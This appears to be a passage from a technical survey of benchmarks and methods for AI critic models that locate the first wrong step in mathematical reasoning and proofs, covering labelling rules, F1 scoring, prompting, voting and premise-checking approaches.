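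A proof checker can also supply some of the labels. Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPRM*, had a model write each step of a proof in both English and Lean, a language for proofs that a program can check, and used the program's verdict as the step label. They then had Claude Opus 5 read 99 of the proofs without the labels. It disputed only one of the 52 proofs labelled correct, but found no error in 20 of the 47 labelled incorrect. In many of these, the mathematics was sound and only the Lean version had failed. The researchers removed the types of failure responsible for most of the false labels, but in each of the two largest remaining types, Claude still judged 13 of 30 flagged steps to be sound. Claude can also be wrong, but the checker's verdict on the Lean version evidently doesn't always apply to the English text.

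### What counts as wrong

ProcessBench does not label steps after the first error, so it needs no rule for judging them. A test that labels every step does need one, and the rules differ. For example, in the solution to cos n° = cos 568°, step 2 uses a false identity, and step 3 then correctly states that cos(−28°) = cos 28°.

- **Judge each step by itself.** Step 3 is correct. PRMBench comes closest to this, since its labels mark only the altered steps as wrong.
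- **Reject whatever rests on an error.** Step 3 is wrong, because it starts from a false result. This is the rule in Hard2Verify. The annotators' instructions give the example of a chain that claims 1 + 1 = 3 and then adds 5 to get 8, where both steps are wrong.
- **Reject everything after the first error.** Step 3 is wrong, and so would be any later step, even one that had nothing to do with step 2. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues label their proofs in this way.

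*AudioProcessBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about sound recordings, details how the second rule applies to chains that revise their earlier reasoning. A later step is wrong if it depends on the earlier error as a "load-bearing premise", and correct if it ignores, retracts or corrects the error. This suits such chains, but the annotator must trace what each step depends on. *AgentProcessBench* adds a neutral label for the steps of tool-using models, and critics have trouble telling neutral steps from incorrect ones.

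A score can be distorted if critics follow one rule and the scoring uses another. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues told critics to mark every step after the first error as wrong. PRMBench's usual score would have penalised critics for following this instruction, so the researchers counted only whether they found the first error. The first error is the same under all three rules, so it is the safest thing to compare across tests.

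The location of the first error can depend on how a test set treats missing justifications. In ProcessBench, leaving out a justification is an error only if the solution isn't valid without it. Pandit and colleagues are stricter and require a proof to support every claim and show that the conditions of every theorem it uses are met. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that an equation held in general after showing it only at a single point. The annotators marked the step wrong, while Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from 2025, accepted it. Labels from Lean can be stricter still, because a true statement fails if the step doesn't prove it.

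These differences may explain some odd results. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested three Claude models on ProcessBench in October 2026, and the models scored between 84.5 and 84.9. OpenAI's much weaker o1-mini had scored 87.9 in December 2024, when Zheng and colleagues ran it with their own prompt. Critics are unlikely to have become worse in those two years. The newer models had different instructions, and a critic that objects to every unsupported claim will lose points on a test that doesn't count some of those claims as errors.

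### From labels to a score

Three quantities describe how well a critic locates errors:

- **Error accuracy (E)** is the share of flawed chains in which the critic names the exact first erroneous step.
- **Correct accuracy (C)** is the share of sound chains that the critic declares free of error.
- **Localization F1** is the harmonic mean of the two, 2EC / (E + C).

Plain accuracy, the share of all chains that the critic gets right, is simpler but depends heavily on the mix of sound and flawed chains. A critic that accepts every chain is right only on the sound ones, so its plain accuracy would be 24% on the Omni-MATH part of ProcessBench, 48% on the GSM8K part, and 95% on a collection in which one chain in twenty is flawed. Its error accuracy is 0 in all three cases, so its F1 is 0. A critic that rejects every chain also has an F1 of 0, because its correct accuracy is 0.

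Real models come close to these extremes. On the GSM8K chains, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, accepted all the error-free chains but found only 7.7% of the errors. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct accepted 33.2% of the error-free chains and found 40.6% of the errors. The first model has higher plain accuracy, about 52% against 37%, but a lower F1, 14.3 against 36.5. F1 is a fairer measure of a critic that hardly ever reports an error.

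F1 is the harmonic mean of a critic's accuracy on correct solutions and its accuracy on flawed ones. It stays close to the lower of the two rates, so a critic can't make up for missing errors by approving everything. An ordinary average would be less severe. On Hard2Verify, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, from December 2024, accepted 41 of the 42 correct proofs and located the error in 2 of the 158 flawed ones. The average of its two rates is 49.4%, while its F1 is 2.5%.

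F1 still doesn't show whether a critic tends to miss errors or reject sound chains. A critic that finds half the errors and accepts every sound chain scores 66.7, and so does one that finds every error but rejects half the sound chains. The first would suit someone who wants few interruptions and the second someone who needs to catch every error, so the rates for erroneous and sound chains should both appear next to the F1.

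Pandit and colleagues treat 50 as the score for random guessing, which is right for a yes-or-no verdict but too high for locating the first wrong step. Suppose a critic says "no error" half the time and otherwise picks one of nine steps at random. It correctly accepts 50% of sound chains but locates only 1 error in 18, for an F1 of 10. A critic with an F1 of 40 is therefore well above chance, though far from reliable.

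Detecting that a chain is flawed is also easier than locating the first error. When GPT-5 (August 2025) labelled every step of the Hard2Verify proofs, it rejected 148 of the 158 flawed ones. When Pandit and colleagues asked it directly for the first error, it named the exact step in 99. The different prompts account for some of the gap, but a high detection rate doesn't imply high error accuracy.

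A critic can name the right step for the wrong reason. *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a critic that correctly blamed step 2 of a problem about handshakes but then changed the answer to 22, when it should have been 12. In that study, critics therefore received credit on ProcessBench only if they also supplied a correction that led to a valid solution. This is a better test of understanding, but it again combines finding errors with fixing them, which error location was meant to separate.

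Other tests use the name F1 for different quantities. F1 normally means the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flags that are right) and recall (the share of errors that get flagged). In DeltaBench, He and colleagues calculate this for the wrong sections of each chain and average over the chains. Song and colleagues combine one F1 for correct steps with another for wrong steps in a weighted sum called PRMScore. Pandit and colleagues use the same formula as ProcessBench but call it "balanced F1" to prevent confusion. A critic's score on one of these tests can't be used to predict its score on another.

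### Misses and false alarms

The terms "false positive" and "false negative" cause similar trouble, because their meaning depends on what a researcher counts as positive. In medicine, a positive test means the doctor found something wrong, but many reward model researchers call a good step positive. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026), for example, a false positive is a wrong step that receives a high reward, and a false negative is a correct step that receives a penalty.

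| Source | What counts as positive | Name for a miss | Name for a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandit and colleagues | A correct step or proof | False positive | False negative |
| Song and colleagues | A correct step | False positive | False negative |
| *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* | A correct step | False positive | False negative |
| He and colleagues | A section with an error | False negative | False positive |
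| Yeadon and colleagues | A chain with an error | False negative | False positive |

A "low false positive rate" can therefore mean either that a critic misses few errors or that it rarely flags sound work. Papers also use different names for the same rates. On the location task, Pandit and colleagues call error accuracy the "true negative rate" and correct accuracy the "true positive rate". Yeadon and colleagues call the share of sound chains that pass "specificity".

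### From a test score to practical use

Error accuracy and correct accuracy are useful for comparing critics because they don't depend on the share of chains that are flawed. But someone using a critic wants to know how often its objections are right, which does depend on that share.

Suppose a critic checks 1,000 solutions, 5% of which are flawed. It flags 80% of the flawed solutions and 10% of the sound ones.

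- Of the 50 flawed solutions, it flags 40 and misses 10.
- Of the 950 sound solutions, it flags 95.
- It raises 135 flags in total, and 40 of them, or about 30%, are right.

In general, if p is the share of flawed solutions, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, the share of flags that are right is

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f).

The same critic would look much better on ProcessBench, where 94% of its flags would be right because about 65% of the chains are flawed. If it also named the exact step every time it detected an error, its localization F1 would be 84.7, about the level of the Claude models in October 2026, though many other pairs of rates give the same F1. A critic can therefore score well on the test and still be wrong in most of its flags if the generator rarely makes mistakes. For half of the flags to be right when the generator's error rate is 5%, the critic would have to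 cut its false alarm rate from 10% to about 4%.

Such a critic can still save work. A person who reads only the 135 flagged solutions will find 40 of the 50 flawed ones, and 1.2% of the 865 that passed are flawed, compared with 5% of the full set. It is poorly suited to rejecting solutions automatically, because it would discard more than two sound ones for every flawed one.

When a critic judges each step separately, longer chains produce more false alarms, as happened with the bracket chains in BIG-Bench Mistake. If the critic wrongly flags each sound step with an independent probability of 2%, only about 67% of sound 20-step chains pass (0.98²⁰). A sound chain of 53 sections, the length of the longest in DeltaBench, would pass only 34% of the time. For 95% of sound 20-step chains to pass, the false-alarm rate per step would have to fall to about 0.26%.

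In practice, false alarms aren't independent, which can soften the effect. GPT-5 wrongly rejected 5.65% of the correct steps in Hard2Verify. If those errors were independent, 59% of sound nine-step proofs would pass, nine steps being about the average length there. GPT-5 passed 36 of the 42 sound proofs, or 86%. Its false alarms must have been concentrated in a few of the sound proofs, or in the correct steps of flawed ones, where they do less harm because the proof deserves rejection anyway. With only 42 sound proofs the figure is rough, but it suggests that calculating from single steps is too pessimistic for some critics, and that test builders should measure the pass rate on whole sound chains.

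## Prompting a general model to find the error

The simplest critic is a general model that is prompted to find the error, with no extra training. For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues asked each model to critique a solution step by step and finish with the number of the earliest wrong step, or −1 if there was none. In December 2024, GPT-4o reached a localization F1 of 61.9, and o1-mini, an early reasoning model, reached 87.9. The best open model, QwQ-32B-Preview, scored 71.5. GPT-4 had done poorly at a similar task in 2023, even on simple word puzzles.

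| Problem collection | GPT-4o: errors located | GPT-4o: sound chains accepted | o1-mini: errors located | o1-mini: sound chains accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 70.0% | 91.2% | 88.9% | 97.9% |
| MATH | 54.4% | 76.6% | 83.5% | 95.1% |
| OlympiadBench | 45.8% | 58.4% | 80.2% | 95.6% |
| Omni-MATH | 45.2% | 65.6% | 74.8% | 91.7% |

On the olympiad problems, GPT-4o located fewer than half of the errors and rejected more than a third of the sound solutions. o1-mini located fewer errors as the problems got harder, but still accepted more than nine in ten sound solutions.

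Scores on the easier half of ProcessBench have barely changed since. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 checked 200 chains from GSM8K and MATH. It identified the exact step in 85 of the 100 flawed chains, came within one step in nine more, and accepted 97 of the 100 sound ones. That is an F1 of 90.6, between o1-mini's 93.2 on GSM8K and 88.9 on MATH. The study's protocol also gives the judge a reference solution, which may have made the task easier. Scores probably can't rise much further, because some of the experts' labels are likely wrong.

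### Harder proofs and newer models

Hard2Verify, the set of 200 olympiad proofs, shows much larger differences between critics. When Pandit and colleagues asked models for the first error in October 2025, GPT-5 scored 69.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro 52.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 39.3. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which had scored 58.0 on ProcessBench, scored 2.5. The open model gpt-oss-120B (August 2025) scored 60.6, higher than every commercial model in the test except GPT-5.

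*Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested 2026 models on the same proofs. It scored the models' verdicts on every step, which gives higher numbers than scoring whether they locate the first error. GPT-5.4 scored 83.9, Claude Opus 4.6 73.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 71.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro 69.5 and the open model GLM-5.2 69.4.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83.1 per step in 2025, but the prompts differ, so the lower score here doesn't necessarily mean that Gemini has become worse. Pandit and colleagues asked for a yes or no on each step and told the critic to reject steps that rest on an earlier error. Wang, Singh and colleagues asked for a list of defects and treated every step not on the list as correct. A critic that lists a mistake once and leaves out the steps that inherit it loses points under Hard2Verify's labels. This may partly explain why Opus 4.6 flagged only 62.5% of the wrong steps,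 although 81.7% of its flags were right. Changing the prompt made little difference for GPT-5.4, which scored 85.3 with the older prompt, close to GPT-5's 85.8 a year earlier.

The best 2026 figures for locating the exact first error come from *FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Experts labeled 350 olympiad-style proofs and 200 university-level proofs, all written by GPT-4o. Each critic read a proof once and either declared it correct or named the first wrong step. The table shows plain accuracy over all the proofs, which can't be compared with F1 scores.

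| Critic (2026) | Olympiad: right verdict | Olympiad: exact step | University: right verdict | University: exact step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88.3% | 72.3% | 87.0% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.9% | 70.9% | 77.5% | 70.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.1% | 71.7% | 77.0% | 64.5% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 71.1% | 48.0% | 82.0% | 72.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 78.6% | 57.7% | 75.5% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 76.0% | 53.7% | 76.5% | 61.0% |

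"Exact step" also counts sound proofs that the critic accepted. Every critic scored lower when it had to name the first erroneous step as well as judge the proof, and GPT-5.4 lost 16 points on the olympiad proofs. GPT-5.4 was exactly right on 87.5% of the linear algebra proofs but only half of the convex analysis proofs, though these samples were small (40 and 30 proofs). GPT-4o is a much weaker generator than the models used for Hard2Verify, so these figures probably overstate the critics' ability.

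### Why weak critics score so low

The weaker critics on Hard2Verify score low because they accept almost every step. When Pandit and colleagues asked models to judge each step, GPT-5 accepted 94.4% of the correct steps and rejected 78.7% of the wrong ones. GPT-4.1 accepted 98.2% of the correct steps but rejected only 14.1% of the wrong ones, and Llama-3.3-70B rejected only 10.1% of the wrong ones.

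Seed-OSS-36B, prompted as a critic, accepted an incomplete step in a proof by Claude Sonnet 4. The proof had to cover every real number α that is not an even integer. Claude wrote α as an odd integer plus a remainder between 2/3 and 1, which leaves out other values, including some just above an even integer. It also invoked a theorem about how multiples of a number spread out, without specifying the estimate it needed. Every sentence in such an argument can be true even when cases are missing, so a critic has to work out which cases the argument should cover.

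The critics in this test rank roughly by their ability to solve hard problems, and Pandit and colleagues suggest that some solving ability may be necessary for checking, but it doesn't seem to be sufficient. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), which tests both writing and checking advanced proofs, reports that a model that can avoid an error in its own proof may still fail to detect the same error in another proof. On one part of the benchmark, Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted 99.5% of the sound proofs but received credit for catching only 41.4% of the flawed ones. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 96.5% and 47.2%. Strong models are therefore still too lenient when the mathematics is advanced enough.

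Weak critics can also make the opposite mistake and report errors in sound chains. On the GSM8K part of ProcessBench, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, accepted only 6.2% of the sound chains and located the first error in 44.4% of the flawed ones.

### Asking for a number or for a verdict on every step

A critic model can be prompted to identify the first wrong step directly or to answer yes or no for every step, with the first "no" marking the error. Pandit and colleagues compared the two prompts on 23 general models. The per-step prompt raised F1 for 12 models and lowered it for 11. The table shows the effect on sound and flawed proofs separately for five of them (the per-step percentages are derived from the researchers' reported averages).

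| Critic (2025) | Sound proofs accepted: number → per step | Errors located: number → per step | Localization F1: number → per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.6% → 85.7% | 62.7% → 67.7% | 69.7 → 75.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.4% → 81.0% | 52.5% → 51.3% | 52.5 → 62.8 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 52.4% → 90.5% | 39.9% → 42.4% | 45.3 → 57.8 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 88.1% → 97.6% | 30.4% → 20.3% | 45.2 → 33.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.9% → 97.6% | 12.0% → 6.3% | 21.3 → 11.9 |

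Pandit and colleagues suggest that the per-step prompt makes a critic inspect each step more closely, which helps models good enough to benefit. This fits GPT-5, which located more errors, but not Gemini 2.5 Pro, which located slightly fewer and gained only because it rejected fewer sound proofs. All five models became more lenient with the per-step prompt. Asking for the number of the first incorrect step may encourage a critic to find one, whereas asking for a list of verdicts makes "yes" an easy answer. Greater leniency helps a critic that raises too many false alarms and harms one that already misses most errors. There are only 42 sound proofs, so one proof moves the acceptance rate by 2.4 points.

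In 2023, Tyen and colleagues found that GPT-4 became stricter when it checked steps one at a time, but they used a separate request for each step. Pandit and colleagues asked for all the verdicts in a single response. It therefore makes sense to test both prompts on each critic, as they recommend, and to look at sound and flawed chains separately.

Another option is to give the critic smaller steps. *FaithSieve* is a procedure that works as follows:

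1. A model splits each step of the proof into single inferences and records what the proof has assumed and what it still has to show at each point.
2. It scores every inference for suspicion and selects the earliest suspicious one, together with some of those before it.
3. It turns each selected inference into an explicit claim and, where possible, translates the claim into Lean, the language for machine-checkable proofs.
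4. If the translation keeps the meaning of the original, a prover tries to prove or refute it.
5. The model combines the evidence and names the first wrong step of the original proof.

With GPT-5.4, the procedure raised exact accuracy from 72.3% to 81.4% on the olympiad proofs and from 75.0% to 84.5% on the university ones. Wang, Wu and colleagues also tested the procedure with parts removed. Splitting the proof without using Lean gave 75.7% on the olympiad proofs. Keeping Lean but checking whole steps gave only 60.9%, well below the simple prompt. A prover that works on a large step can find its own route to the conclusion and so confirm a step whose reasoning is wrong. Relaxing the check on the translation's meaning also lowered accuracy, to 70.9%.

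### Longer thinking, votes and pooled findings

Pandit and colleagues tested two ways for a critic to use extra computation: thinking longer before it answers and answering several times. Moving from the low to the high reasoning setting raised the per-step score of gpt-oss-120B from 61.5 to 74.6 and that of gpt-oss-20B from 59.7 to 70.9. GPT-5 improved by about 12% relative to its score at the low setting.

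Majority voting helped much less. The researchers drew 32 short answers per proof from gpt-oss-20B at its low setting and took majority votes on each step over samples of 4 to 16 answers. The votes scored barely better than a single answer. The researchers argue that checking a proof is sequential work, so repeated quick readings don't replace a careful one.

Majority voting can also fail to improve overall results because it makes a critic more reliable on errors it usually catches and less reliable on those it usually misses. Suppose a critic catches a particular error in 30% of its attempts, independently each time. A majority of nine attempts will then catch it only about 10% of the time. If the critic catches the error in 70% of attempts, the majority will catch it about 90% of the time. Over a whole test set, these two effects can cancel out.

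Voting over eight answers did help in ProcessBench, raising the average score across its four parts from 58.5 to 61.2 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and from 49.1 to 71.5 for QwQ-32B-Preview. But Zheng and colleagues generated the single answers by always picking the most likely next word, and sampled the answers for the vote randomly. Some of QwQ's large gain may come from this difference.

If a critic misses most errors, pooling the findings of several attempts makes more sense than taking a vote. Wang, Singh and colleagues had several critics list defects independently and compared ways of combining the lists on Hard2Verify. A majority vote caught only 38% to 63% of the wrong steps, because the critics seldom flagged exactly the same step. Merging the lists captured most of the possible gain. In the full procedure, the critics also debate the defects under a moderator that is given their arguments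 but not the proof. The debate scored higher than the merged list for four of the six groups and lower for two, so most of the benefit comes from several independent readings.

The critics can be copies of the same model. Three copies of gpt-oss-120B reached 82.3 per step after debate, 13 points more than the best single copy. They also beat one reading by Claude Opus 4.6 (73.7) and cost about $12 for the 200 proofs, compared with $79 for Claude. Adding four other models to GPT-5.4 raised its score only from 83.9 to 84.4.

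The same study suggests that a critic should describe the error as well as locate it. In one experiment, an open model, nemotron-3-super, retried 877 contest solutions in which the critics had reported a defect. Given only the locations, it corrected 146 of the 372 wrong answers and spoiled 27 of the 505 right ones. Given a description and a severity rating for each defect as well, it corrected 181 and spoiled 18. The experiment had no retry without feedback, so it doesn't show how much the locations alone helped.

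### Giving the critic a reference solution

*LLMs cannot spot math errors* (Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar, 2025) tests whether models find errors better when they can compare a student's steps with a worked solution instead of solving the problem first. The test set had 1,002 incorrect student solutions to grade-school problems and 2,077 flawed solutions to harder problems from PRM800K. The critics, which were models from 2024, received either no reference, the reference solution, or a "corrected student solution". The same model wrote this corrected solution beforehand, using the reference to change only what was wrong and keeping the student's method.

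| Critic | Grade school: no reference | Grade school: reference | Grade school: corrected | PRM800K: no reference | PRM800K: reference | PRM800K: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.5% | 63.6% | 64.6% | 39.3% | 43.7% | 49.4% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 49.9% | 62.4% | 64.8% | 24.1% | 39.5% | 47.9% |
| LearnLM-1.5-Pro | 54.9% | 64.1% | 63.7% | 42.5% | 49.7% | 51.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 45.0% | 30.4% | 19.1% | 21.9% | 28.5% | 21.5% |
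| Random step | 18.3% | – | – | 9.5% | – | – |

The reference solution helped most models, but even with it they missed more than a third of the error locations on the easier problems, partly because a reference often solves the problem differently. In one problem about kitchens on a space station, the student took six steps and introduced an unknown x, while the reference took three steps without one. The two solutions shared no intermediate value until the student's fourth step. The corrected version of the student's solution follows the student's steps, so the first place where the two differ is usually the error.

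This works only if the correction is right. Qwen2.5-72B-Math, which Alibaba trained to solve mathematics problems, often left the student's first error in place and invented later steps to reach the known answer, even though it could solve the same problems by itself. Across all the models, Srivatsa and colleagues found only a weak correlation between solving a problem and locating the error in a student's solution.

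The study's title is too strong even for these models, which did far better than chance. The test also contained no sound solutions, so it can't show whether a reference makes a critic reject valid solutions that use a different method. Another risk is that critics defer to a reference answer even when it is wrong, as Yeadon and colleagues found.

### Twelve prompts and a vote

*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) examines how critics miss errors and whether better prompts can prevent this. In April 2026 the team compared GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with four smaller open models on three collections of human-graded olympiad proofs. The critics judged whole proofs, and a proof counted as correct only if it had full marks. The critics were scored on balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on correct proofs and their accuracy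 on incorrect ones.

The smaller models were closer in accuracy to the large ones than their size would suggest. Average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the smaller models more often changed their verdict when asked about the same proof three times. Their miss rate was also 13.3 points higher on average, while the average false alarm rates of the two groups differed by only 1.1 points.

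By reading the critiques of flawed proofs that the critics had accepted, the researchers identified two common ways to miss an error:

- **Repeating the flawed argument.** In one proof, the generator combined inequalities in a way that isn't valid. GPT-OSS-120B went through the same combination and approved it.
- **Silently repairing the argument.** In another, the proof left out part of a case analysis. GPT-OSS-120B made up the missing justification and then judged the proof as if it had been there.

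The second failure is understandable, because readers who know a subject often fill in small gaps. A critic has to detect when it is supplying reasoning that the generator left out.

The researchers then searched for prompts that would prevent these failures. They took 140 flawed and 60 sound proofs, and GPT-5 Mini described the error in each flawed one using a correct proof and a grading guide. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, wrote and revised prompts for GPT-OSS-120B, aiming for at least one prompt to lead the model to the right error in each flawed proof. The researchers used a separate call to GPT-OSS-120B to judge whether a critique matched the description.

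The search produced 12 prompts. One, called Logic Chain Verifier, has the critic list the premises of each claim and check that the conclusion follows from them. It caught the invalid inequality. Another, Proof Repair, makes use of the critic's tendency to repair arguments. It asks the critic what changes would make the proof correct, and if any are needed, the proof is incorrect. This prompt caught the incomplete case analysis.

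GPT-OSS-120B found 137 of the 140 errors when the results from all 12 prompts were combined (the paper's list of contributions gives 135). It found 108 with the strictest single prompt, which tells the critic to assume that the proof is wrong. This suggests that the model could recognise most of these errors but that no single prompt reliably got it to do so.

The 137 figure is a best case for several reasons. An error counts as found if any of the 12 prompts found it, and the search tuned the prompts on these same proofs. Some wording looks specific to them. One prompt warns about false lemmas on splitting trees and names a particular star-shaped graph, although the instructions had called for general prompts. Models also wrote the answer key and compared the critiques with it, and the researchers inspected only 15 of the 140 error descriptions. When the researchers ran the prompts on GPT-OSS-20B,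 it also reported an error in 137 of the flawed proofs, but only 85.4% of its findings (about 117) matched the described error. Qwen3.5-35B reported errors in 90, of which about 76 matched.

The prompts also cause many false alarms. The worst prompt, used alone, rejected 37.3% of the sound proofs. If a single objection were enough to reject a proof, false alarms would add up over the 12 prompts, as they do over the steps of a long chain. The prompts therefore can't serve as a critic without a rule for weighing their verdicts.

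Naik and colleagues therefore ran a second search, this time for balanced accuracy. The resulting critic makes 12 requests per proof. Five use the same general grading prompt, and the other seven each use a different specialised prompt, such as one for checking that the proof meets the conditions of every theorem it applies. The critic accepts the proof if at least 8 of the 12 verdicts are "correct", so five objections are enough to reject it. This rule is stricter than a majority vote but much more lenient than rejecting a proof on a single objection.

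On ProofBench, one of the two collections the search had not used, Qwen3.5-35B rose from 75.5% to 85.2%, slightly above the two large models. It also gave the same verdict three times on 92.0% of the proofs, up from 76.8%. On the collection that supplied the tuning proofs, the smaller GPT-OSS-120B still missed 14% of the flawed proofs with the 12 requests, compared with 5% for GPT-5.2 with one request at its high reasoning setting.

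The variety of the prompts seems to matter. Repeating the best single prompt 12 times worked less well, even with the most favourable threshold chosen afterwards. Merging all the instructions into one long prompt also worked less well, performing about the same as an ordinary prompt. Repeated answers to one prompt tend to miss the same errors, while separate prompts about theorem conditions and missing cases direct the critic to different parts of the proof. The final vote gives only a verdict on the whole proof, so locating the error still requires reading the individual objections, which may point to different steps.

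### A stricter check of research-level proofs

Sun (June 2026) took the checking of individual steps further in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*. An agent tries to write out each step of a proof in more detail, on the assumption that a step that is hard to expand may contain a gap. For each step, the agent lists what it takes from the proof itself, which outside results it needs, and which routine rules it applies. It must support each outside result with a proof or a precise source.

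Every step starts as "open". The agent marks it "verified" once the detailed version is complete, or "flawed" if it can point to a specific false statement or invalid inference. It then examines each supposed flaw again, to avoid rejecting a proof over wording. It accepts the proof only if it has verified every step. If it makes no progress in five consecutive rounds, it rejects the proof, so it can reject a proof merely because it fails to understand it.

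Sun tested the agent on 21 proofs from FirstProof, a set of research problems that mathematicians put to AI systems in 2026. Experts had judged 11 of the proofs valid and 10 invalid. A critic got credit for an invalid proof only if it also identified a faulty step. The table shows averages over three runs. Codex is OpenAI's programming agent, here running the same model as Sun's agent.

| Critic | Valid proofs accepted (of 11) | Invalid proofs caught (of 10) | Total (of 21) |
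|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof | 8.33 | 7.67 | 16 |
| Codex 5.4, whole proof | 7.33 | 8 | 15.33 |
| Codex 5.4, sentence by sentence | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Sun's agent | 8 | 10 | 18 |

The ten invalid proofs presented false mathematics in a rigorous style. The checks of whole proofs missed about two of them. The agent caught all ten but failed to verify three valid proofs. Sun attributes these three failures to conventions that specialists leave unstated. For example, one proof divided by the diagonal entries of a matrix described only as positive semi-definite. Such a matrix can have zeros on its diagonal, but experts assume that the matrices in this field do not.

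The sample is far too small to rank the methods. A critic that misses a quarter of invalid proofs would catch all ten about 6% of the time. The agent caught only one more than the sentence-by-sentence check, and the two had the same total. Most of the benefit may therefore come from reading in small pieces rather than from the detailed record-keeping.

Gemini 3.1 Pro did better than all of them, judging all 21 proofs correctly with a single request to "find any flaws or nontrivial gaps". Sun suspects that Gemini's training included public discussion of these proofs, which is plausible because experts' comments on them were online. The agent would still have to do better on unpublished proofs to show that its extra work is necessary.

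## Telling the source of an error from the step where it shows

A critic that reads a chain in order and stops at the first step it rejects can stop too late. Suppose a baker has 60 eggs. She uses a third of them on Monday, half of what is left on Tuesday and 15 on Wednesday. A generator works out how many remain:

- **s₀:** A third of 60 is 20, so 40 eggs are left after Monday.
- **s₁:** On Tuesday she uses half, which is 30 eggs.
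- **s₂:** 40 − 30 = 10, so 10 eggs are left after Tuesday.
- **s₃:** 10 − 15 = −5, so −5 eggs remain.

The right answer is 5, because half of the remaining 40 eggs is 20. The first erroneous step is s₁, which takes half of the original 60 instead. Half of 60 is 30 and s₂ subtracts correctly, so nothing looks wrong until s₃ produces a negative number of eggs. A critic that doesn't check s₁ carefully will accept it and mark s₃ as the first error.

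Real critics also tend to pick a step after the source of the error, as GPT-4o and o3-mini did with the bracket chains. Researchers have proposed several ways to find the source without training a new critic.

### Checking a step against its premises

Most steps depend on only a few earlier ones. Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs*, attach to each step a list of its premises, meaning the smallest set of earlier steps needed to verify it. In the egg chain, s₂ needs s₀ and s₁, while s₃ needs only s₂. Their method, PARC, works as follows:

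1. A model lists the premises of each step.
2. It checks the step's calculation in isolation.
3. It checks whether the step is consistent with its premises.
4. A search through the links marks every step that is sound in itself but rests on a wrong one.

The researchers call an error that originates in a step "native" and an inherited one an "accumulation error". In the egg chain, s₁ passes the calculation check but should fail the consistency check, because 40 eggs were left and half of 40 is 20, not 30. However, s₁ as written uses the 60 from the problem and nothing from s₀, so a model that lists only what the step uses will leave out the number of eggs left, which is what exposes the mistake.

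Mukherjee and colleagues tested PARC on solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024. The table shows how often GPT-4o (2024) classified steps correctly in GSM8K solutions with wrong answers.

| Type of step | With all earlier steps | With premises only |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 95.8% | 94.2% |
| Native error | 48.2% | 55.1% |
| Accumulation error | 13.2% | 44.9% |

Most of the improvement is in recognising inherited errors, which doesn't help a critic find the first error. The gain on native errors does help, and it was larger for Llama-3.1-70B (2024), which rose from 60.9% to 75.3%. That model also became less reliable on correct steps, falling from 96.8% to 88.8%. Another model, o1-preview, produced the labels, and the researchers found problems with 5 of the 71 error labels they checked by hand.

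### Checking one block at a time

Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Graph of Verification*, argue that listing premises is unreliable for solutions written in ordinary prose. Their method, GoV, lets the user choose how much text the critic checks at once. For formal calculations, the critic can check a single sum with its two inputs. For written solutions, it checks one paragraph at a time and also sees every paragraph it has already accepted. Checking stops at the first rejection.

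On a set of olympiad problems from ProcessBench, GoV raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-72B (September 2024) on solutions with errors to 49.4%, from 33.7% when the model read the whole solution at once. Accuracy on correct solutions fell from 88.5% to 84.0%. In testing, GoV cost between 3 and 10 times as much as reading the whole solution at once.

One example is about snowshoes for six sled dogs, at $12 a pair. The solution assumed that a pair covers one leg, so it counted 24 pairs instead of 12. A critic reading the whole solution repeated this assumption and approved it. When the critic judged the paragraph containing the assumption separately, it pointed out that a pair covers two legs.

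GoV therefore helps when a wrong block looks wrong on close inspection. If the critic misses the error, though, the method can make it harder to find later, because the prompt presents all accepted blocks as correct. In the egg chain, a critic that had accepted s₁ would check s₃ with s₁ given as correct. It would then stop at s₃, and the method cannot go back to s₁.

### Working back from a later inconsistency

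Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, designed Progression-aware Reasoning Origin (PRO) to go back. It adds a check in the other direction and then compares possible sources:

1. The incoming check asks whether a step follows from the problem and the accepted steps before it.
2. The outgoing check asks whether the step provides a valid basis for the next one.
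3. If a step passes the incoming check but fails the outgoing one, a model splits it and the next step into smaller pieces and checks them again.
4. At the first step that fails the incoming check, or whose conflict survives this closer look, PRO draws up a list of up to five possible sources, including that step.
5. A model rewrites each candidate and repeats the checks to see whether the repair removes the inconsistency.
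6. The model chooses the source using the repair results, the order of the candidates and the place where the problem appeared.

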